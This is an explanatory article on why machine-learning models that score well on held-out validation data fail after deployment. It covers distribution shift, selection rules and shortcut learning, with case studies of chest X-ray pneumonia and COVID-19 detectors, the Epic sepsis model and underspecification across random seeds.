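# Why models that score well in validation fail in deployment, and how to select models for the conditions they will meet

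## Validation scores, distribution shift and rules for choosing a model

Model selection means choosing one of several trained models. The candidates may differ in architecture, in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training), or only in when training stopped. The developer usually sets aside part of the data, trains the candidates on the rest, scores each one on the held-out part, and keeps the one that scores best. If the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data and nobody has altered them, the result is a *clean validation score*.

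The data a chosen model meets in use may come from a different distribution than the data it learned from, a difference called *distribution shift*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and it would also have done well on held-out samples collected the same way. But students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels and diet, among other things, and a classifier that had learned those differences would be useless in a clinic.

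### What a held-out score guarantees

Write $f$ for a model, $X$ for an input, $f(X)$ for the model's prediction and $Y$ for the correct label. A distribution $P$ assigns a probability to every pair of input and label. The *risk* of the model on $P$ is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = E_P[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly without all of $P$, but a held-out sample gives a good estimate. With $n$ examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses this to derive a rule of thumb that about 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. It puts the number at about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

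*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. A model can meet that contract and still fail badly on a small group of cases, and the contract no longer applies once the data change. A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use (for the startup, the blood donor's age). And one training procedure can produce many models that have equal clean scores but behave differently on other data, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. They recommend stress tests, each of which checks one required behaviour that the clean score does not measure.

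The developer must also have fixed the model before looking at the held-out data. If someone compares twenty candidates on one validation set and keeps the best, that model probably won partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. A larger validation set reduces this error and a fresh test set exposes it, but neither helps if both sets come from a different distribution from the deployment data.

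A drop in accuracy after deployment does not prove that the developer chose the wrong model. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) points out that validation remains useful for selection as long as it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as the deployment loss does. If every candidate loses twenty points in deployment, the one with the best validation score may still be the right choice, but selection fails if the shift changes which model is best.

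### Inputs, label frequencies and the relation between them

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and the usual name for a distribution shift depends on which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change and the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ stays put. A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
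- **Label shift**: the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change, while $P(X \mid Y)$, the way each class looks, does not. Influenza produces much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more of the patients in a January waiting room have it.
- **Concept shift**: the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so the correct label for one and the same picture depends on where the user lives.

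Usage varies slightly. For example, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses "concept shift" only when the relation between inputs and labels changes while either the input distribution or the label frequencies stay the same. It puts more complicated cases, which include many real shifts, under "other".

The distinction matters for selection because it determines how far a developer can repair the validation score without collecting new labels. Under pure covariate shift the repair is almost mechanical. Let $Q$ be the deployment distribution, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in training and in deployment. Then

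$$R_Q(f) = E_P\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\text{loss}(f(X), Y)\right]$$

so the developer can keep the old validation examples and change how much each one counts. If night-time images make up a tenth of the validation set and half of what a camera will record, each night-time image counts five times and each daytime image a bit more than half. Applied to cross-validation (repeated splitting of the data into training and validation parts), this is the importance-weighted method that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recommends attention to it because ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, whereas the weighted version gives an estimate of the deployment error whose bias vanishes as the data grow.

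The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is unknown, but the developer can estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish unlabelled deployment inputs from an equal number of validation inputs. The classifier's odds that an input came from deployment are an estimate of the ratio. The analogous correction for label shift uses the weights $q(y)/p(y)$, which the developer can estimate from the model's average predictions on the new data and the known rates at which it confuses one class with another.

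Weighting can only give more influence to examples already in the validation set. If the set contains no cartoons, no finite weight can make up for their absence. Both corrections also assume that the developer knows which kind of shift to expect and already has inputs from the new conditions, but developers often lack this knowledge and data when they choose a model.

Concept shift is worse. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same, but every animal that used to count as a cat now counts as a dog, and vice versa. No statistic of the inputs could reveal this change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats concept shift as the hardest type for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Robust learning requires some assumption about how training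 and deployment resemble each other.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, was the most prevalent kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers a plausible explanation. People label images consistently, so shifts in computer vision mostly affect the inputs, but tables often omit variables that affect the outcome. Two workers with the same age, schooling and occupation may earn quite different amounts in two states because of something the table doesn't record, so the relation between the recorded variables and income appears to change from one state to the other. Liu and colleagues warn that benchmarks have implicitly concentrated on covariate shift, and that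 conclusions about which algorithms perform well can fail when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. A selection rule that works on altered photographs may therefore be of little use for choosing a credit model.

### Drift and adversarial pressure

A shift also has a cause, and for selection the important thing about the cause is whether it responds to the model.

*Drift* is shift that develops over time, typically without anyone intending it. For example, traffic camera lenses wear and the images slowly degrade, or a recommendation system trained in winter keeps offering Santa hats after Christmas. In these cases, the developer's choice between models A and B doesn't affect the future data, so it makes sense to compare their risks on next year's data.

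*Adversarial pressure* is shift produced by someone who chooses inputs, or changes behaviour, to make the model fail. Spammers whose messages are blocked write new ones unlike anything in the filter's training data. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts to approve loans by footwear, applicants will switch to Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. In both cases, the deployment distribution depends on the deployed model. The relevant risk is therefore $R_{Q(f)}(f)$, rather than the $R_Q(f)$ used for drift, where $Q$ is fixed even if unknown. Attacks on an old model are weak evidence about a new one, so someone has to attack each candidate afresh to measure its risk.

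### Three rules and an invented example

A *selection rule* is the procedure that turns measurements on the candidates into the choice of one of them. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of candidates and $P_1, \dots, P_K$ a list of conditions the developer thinks possible, such as clean data, data from a new site and data under attack. Three simple rules are:

$$\text{Clean rule:} \quad \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f)$$

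$$\text{Average rule:} \quad \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_{P_k}(f), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

$$\text{Worst-case rule:} \quad \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{k} R_{P_k}(f)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share of deployment that the developer expects condition $k$ to take up.

Suppose a developer has three models and has measured their accuracy in three conditions. All the numbers are invented.

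| Model | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Average, weights 0.6/0.3/0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 20 | 80.0 | 20 |
| B | 92 | 84 | 60 | 86.4 | 60 |
| C | 88 | 85 | 75 | 85.8 | 75 |

The developer would choose a different model under each rule using the same measurements: A under the clean rule, B under the average rule (with 60% clean data, 30% shifted and 10% attacked), and C under the worst-case rule.

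If the weights are changed to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the averages become 91.5 for A, 90.7 for B and 87.5 for C, and the average rule picks A again. If deployment held only clean and attacked data, A would have the best average when attacks made up less than about 7% of the traffic, B between about 7% and 21%, and C above that. The choice therefore depends on the developer's estimate of how often attacks will occur, which may be little more than a guess.

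Each of these rules relies on a forecast of deployment conditions. The clean rule is the average rule with all the weight on the training distribution, so a developer who uses it is forecasting that deployment will match training, usually without noticing. The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it does need a list of conditions, and it treats an unlikely condition on that list the same as an everyday one. If we remove the attacked condition from the table, the worst-case rule still selects C, even though C's only remaining advantage over B is one point on shifted data and it scores four points lower on clean data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the general point that model selection "requires assumptions about how the test data relates to the training data".

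Preparing for the wrong conditions can lower accuracy more than taking no precaution. If the developer fears attacks and ships C, but the deployment weights are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, users get 87.5% accuracy, while the clean rule would have given them 91.5%. The opposite mistake, shipping A when the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gives accuracy 6.4 points lower than B's. Which mistake loses more accuracy depends on the numbers, and these are invented.

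Opponents can change the weights by responding to the model that is deployed. An opponent who finds that A is right only 20% of the time under attack has every reason to attack more often, so a weight of 0.02 estimated for attacks before A's launch may be too low afterwards. This is the best argument for the worst-case rule where opponents exist. It is much weaker where they do not, since a camera lens, for example, does not wear faster when the model handles blur badly.

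Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, criticise both the average and the worst case as criteria. A model with a good average can perform poorly on large parts of the range of possible conditions. Optimising for the worst case tends to give overly conservative models, because the worst outcome is unlikely in practice. If the list is meant to cover every possible domain (a group of data with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera), the worst-case problem also has no solution without restrictions on how domains may differ. They propose minimising a quantile instead. A model's quantile is the smallest error level that it stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$ over the conditions it may meet, and the rule chooses the model whose quantile is lowest. If the weights 0.6/0.3/0.1 are treated as probabilities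 and $\alpha = 0.8$, the quantiles are 30% for A, 16% for B and 15% for C, so the rule chooses C. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are 5%, 8% and 12%, so it chooses A. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst-case rule. The parameter is easier to interpret than a list of weights, but the developer still has to choose it, and estimating the quantile precisely requires data from many domains.

### When a substitute for validation chooses worse

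Real experiments also show the danger of replacing the clean score with something more sophisticated. Nagarsekar and colleagues trained pools of 48 small neural networks on prediction tasks from biology. They compared each network's rank on validation data with its rank on shifted deployment data, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated. On molecular tasks the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, so validation was still a fair guide. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10. These results fit the broader evidence that *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) summarises, in which accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data sometimes rise together, sometimes are unrelated and sometimes move in opposite directions.

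The researchers then tried a substitute signal, computed from the activations of the trained network and motivated by the idea that networks in flat regions of the loss surface generalise better. They hoped it would help most where validation was weakest, but on the protein task with the correlation of −0.10, adding the signal to the validation score led to significantly worse choices than validation alone. In that task, the training data held only the less fit protein variants and deployment held only fitter ones. The network that extrapolated best was four times as wide as the one validation favoured and had about twice the learning rate. On the other protein task, the signal seemed to improve the choice in all 20 repetitions, but it had typically selected a network with 99.8% of its units dead, which gave nearly the same answer for every protein. That network had a low squared error because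 guessing the average was hard to beat under that shift, but it was useless for ranking proteins.

These results come from small networks and a handful of tasks, so they do not rule out better substitutes for validation. But they show why a measure that correlates with good generalisation still has to beat plain validation at choosing models.

### Training for robustness and selecting for it

A developer can also try to make a model robust during training by changing the loss it minimises. The developer still has to choose a model afterwards, because a robust training method produces a different candidate for each combination of hyperparameters and stopping point.

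Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured the two steps separately. They used four datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a minority. In one, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the larger class has 3,498 training pictures on its usual background and 184 on the other, so the background usually predicts the class. They scored each model by its accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and background (or its equivalent in the other datasets) on which the model does worst. For each training method, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and used a validation set to choose the combination and the stopping point.

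Group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the group with the highest loss, averaged 80.5% worst-group accuracy over the four datasets when the researchers also selected models by worst-group accuracy. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, it reached 65.6%. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss and ignores the groups, reached 73.5% with worst-group selection and 57.9% with average selection. Ordinary training with worst-group selection therefore beat the robust method with average selection by about eight points. In this comparison, changing the selection rule made a difference of roughly 15 points, and changing the training method made a difference of seven to eight.

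The stopping point is part of the reason. Worst-group accuracy under the robust method peaked early in training and then declined, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy could easily choose a model saved after the peak. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm for unseen domains incomplete unless it includes a method for choosing its hyperparameters.

The experiment favored worst-group selection in one respect. The validation set was labeled with the same groups that appeared in the test set, so the list of conditions to check was certain to be correct. A developer sending a model to a hospital that contributed no data has to write that list without having seen the conditions there.

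## Medical models that failed at new hospitals and clinics

Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and how often they see each disease, so a diagnostic model can face a distribution shift even between hospitals in the same city. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same image-recognition network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

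They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
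| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's data did worse at the other hospital, by 5.5 and 8.5 points. Neither had a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop reliably.

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the two test sets together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on them separately. The combined score is higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. When the test sets are merged, many of the pairs used to compute the AUC consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule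 that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861 on the merged set.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it hardly depended on them, since on average almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

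The pneumonia network could use the hospital to make predictions. To test whether it did, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out data from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
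| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five networks' ranking by clean score is the exact reverse of their ranking by Indiana score. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap and each clean score comes from a cohort with its own division of cases, so no developer would have compared these five numbers. But scores fell significantly from clean to Indiana in all four unbalanced cohorts and hardly fell in the balanced one.

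### Why lower clean risk favours the shortcut

The hospital's identity is a shortcut here, and nothing went wrong in the optimisation when the network picked it up. Zech and colleagues trained with the cross-entropy loss, and under that loss the model with the lowest risk is the one that outputs the true probability $P(Y=1 \mid X)$. The input $X$ is the whole picture, including any marks of the hospital. Write $z$ for the findings in the lungs and $s$ for the hospital, and suppose that pneumonia looks the same in both places. Bayes' rule then gives

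$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid z,s)}{P(Y=0 \mid z,s)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid s)}{P(Y=0 \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(z \mid Y=1)}{P(z \mid Y=0)}$$

The first factor on the right is about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a 43-fold difference. If a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it (an invented figure), the risk-minimising output is an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH, and both are correct. At a third hospital, where 1% of patients have pneumonia but the scanner produces images like Mount Sinai's, the network outputs 84% for the same shadow, although the correct probability is about 9%.

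More images from the same two hospitals would not help, because they would only let the network estimate the same probabilities, including the 43-fold factor, more precisely. A network that ignored the hospital would have a higher clean risk, so a developer who compared the two networks on held-out data would reject the one that works better at other hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data does not necessarily fix shortcut learning.

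The formula also accounts for the odd row in the first table. Within one hospital the first factor is the same for every patient, so it cannot change their order, and the network gained almost nothing from it when tested on either hospital's patients alone. In a new hospital, some images may resemble Mount Sinai's and others the NIH's. The learned factor then moves patients up or down the ranking for no medical reason, which would explain the low Indiana scores of networks trained on the unbalanced cohorts.

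Changing the data so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label did help, as in the balanced cohort. A developer can also penalise the model during training for relying on the shortcut. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a classifier not to depend on whether the X-ray beam entered the chest from the front or the back. It did better at an outside hospital than a standard classifier. Both remedies require the developer to identify the shortcut first.

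### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. In the usual training set, all the positive images came from one source and all the negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Their replica of this training set had 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset that seemed less prone to this problem because its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain, though still from two separate collections.

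Each network was saved at the point in training where its validation AUC was highest. The networks trained on the two datasets scored 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the drop. The first was that the network was too complex, but a simpler network and a logistic regression showed the same gap. The second was that the task had changed, since an image chosen for publication probably shows visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

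The researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output, to see which features mattered. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image corners, arrows and the letters that mark left and right. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also the letters and the borders of the image.

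Saliency maps are suggestive at best, so the most convincing evidence came from editing the images. The researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and changed nothing else. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

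Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes Janizek as saying that a new architecture made little difference, while better data made a large one. This limits any selection rule, because if every candidate learned from the same confounded images, the developer can only choose among models that rely on the letters in those images.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

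A clinic may also be unable to supply the kind of input the developers had. Google built a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand was an obvious place to use it because the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million diabetic patients. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist for review.

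For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Photographs taken in ordinary clinic rooms were often worse than those in the development data. When the system rejected a poor image, the nurse had to take another or refer the patient. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it is not evidence that the model misread the images it accepted.

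The usual validation score leaves out the images a model rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model is right on 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20% of the images the clinic produces, while another is right on 92% and rejects 5%. The first model scores higher in validation, but in the clinic it gives 76% of patients a correct answer at the first attempt, compared with 87% for the second.

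### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

A 2021 external validation found that the model performed much worse than earlier reports had led hospitals to expect. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the main results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% (the model flagged one in three patients who developed sepsis) and a positive predictive value of 12% (about one in eight flagged patients had it). *Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts for every true case, which is compatible with the 12% figure because one patient can set off many alerts.

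Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis very well in old records but is of little use as a warning.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

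| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figures were roughly right. The original model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The revised model did better at every site and on every measure, though most of its alerts are still false.

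The table also somewhat overstates the model's performance. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers, following Epic's advice, left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

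Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, before any clinician saw its output (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. With the definition used to train it and a balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

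The 0.89 also uses that definition, and it is less impressive than it looks for the same reason as the pneumonia network's 0.931. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis occurred in only 0.3% of those. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. Much of the overall score comes from distinguishing patients who will go home from those who will be admitted, which is not the hard part of a doctor's job. Differences in patient mix may also explain some of the difference between the Michigan and MetroHealth results.

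According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the revised model reduces deaths.

### Choosing by the score at an outside hospital

The obvious alternative to the clean rule is to choose the candidate model that scores best at a hospital outside the training data. This catches any shortcut that doesn't hold at that hospital. Among the five engineered pneumonia cohorts, this rule would have chosen the network with the lowest clean score instead of the one with the highest.

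Testing at a new hospital doesn't always change which model is chosen. The three networks in the first table rank the same way in Indiana as on their own held-out data, so either score selects the network trained on both hospitals, even though its clean score was inflated. Similarly, a hospital that had compared Epic's two models at any one of the four sites would have chosen the revised one. However, the revised model had been tuned at every site, which made it more likely to win at all four.

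Testing on outside data does not expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well in an outside dataset as in their own. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a model can score better on both by recognising men. DeGrave's team concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, even though the outside AUC was well above chance. Zech and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube, so that tubes are common in X-rays labelled as showing the condition. A model that detects tubes might do well at hospitals everywhere and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Epic's model had the same flaw because it used antibiotics, a treatment, as a predictor.

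Catching these cases requires a stress test aimed at the suspected feature, like the exchange of letters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a related check on the dataset, which uses classifiers that respond to one irrelevant image property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

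Small outside samples also make it hard to separate models that perform similarly. With 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, the 95% interval for the best network ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many cases, or about 15,000 images at Indiana's rate of disease.

There is also little direct evidence for the rule. Neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues chose a model by its score at one outside hospital and then checked that choice at another. Their results show that the clean score can mislead, but not that a score from one outside hospital is a reliable way to choose a model.

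### One outside success and the next hospital

Van Calster and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and the test results of individual models support that claim. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the original Epic sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the most favourable test could have bought a model that was useless for its own patients. Zech and colleagues cite a milder example from retinal screening, where one research group's networks had AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems.

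Hospitals are usually advised to validate a model on their own patients before using it, but health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without doing so. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation, and their alert thresholds strongly support it. A Michigan hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Dutta and colleagues show how to validate a model safely by running it for five and a half months and storing its predictions without anyone acting on them. Even small hospitals can get a usable estimate by pooling their data. The two critical access hospitals in the study had 102 sepsis cases between them, which gave an AUC of 0.89 (interval 0.86 to 0.92).

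Validating a model at the hospital where it will be used can also miss problems. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken with portable machines on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, because the two used different manufacturers' equipment and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and validated only at Mount Sinai could score well there partly by recognising the machine. The machine remains a valid clue to pneumonia risk as long as nothing changes, but the doctor already knows which ward the patient is on, and the advantage disappears when the hospital buys new scanners.

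A local result can also go out of date, which is a form of drift. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The model scored 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran on to January 2022.

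## Identically trained models that behave differently outside the training data

Training pushed the pneumonia networks towards recognising the hospital because doing so lowered their clean risk. In other cases the training data don't determine which features a network will rely on, a problem called underspecification. Two networks that differ only in their random seed may then perform differently on pictures from a new camera. The seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues at Google looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language, health records and genomics, and found it in all five.

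### Many solutions with the same clean score

A *pipeline* is the full procedure that produces a model, including the data, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the validation. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models a pipeline could return. The models whose clean risk is as good as tied for best are

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \}$$

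where $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to measure or to care about. The pipeline is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many distinct models. Each training run returns one of them, and the seed settles which. The observation that many models fit the same data equally well is older than deep learning. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces it to Breiman's work of 2001 and gives its usual name, the Rashomon effect.

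D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. In perhaps the simplest case, a model predicts $y$ as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings of two sensors. In the training data the sensors always agree and both equal $y$, so every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ has zero error.

Gradient descent has to stop somewhere on that line. Since the two inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value throughout training. The run ends at

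$$w_1 = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

A run that starts with $d = 0.8$ ends with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and one that starts with $d = -0.6$ ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both models score perfectly on clean data. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the first model outputs 90% of the correct value and the second outputs 20%.

More data from two working sensors would only give the same equation again. A penalty on large weights would break the tie by setting both weights to 0.5. That is sensible if the sensors are equally likely to fail, but a poor choice if the developer knows that the second one is fragile.

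One of the study's introductory examples is an epidemic model in which an infected person infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While almost everybody is susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. To take invented numbers, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2.5$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. But in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with 6%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the peaks it predicted depended on the distribution from which they drew the starting value of $D$.

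### What happened when only the seed changed

For the real pipelines, the researchers trained a batch of models that differed only in the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice. They checked that the clean scores were nearly equal, then compared the models on stress tests. If the stress-test scores vary much more than the clean scores, the clean score does not determine the behaviour being tested.

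The image experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same weights, pretrained on a far bigger image collection. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

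| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

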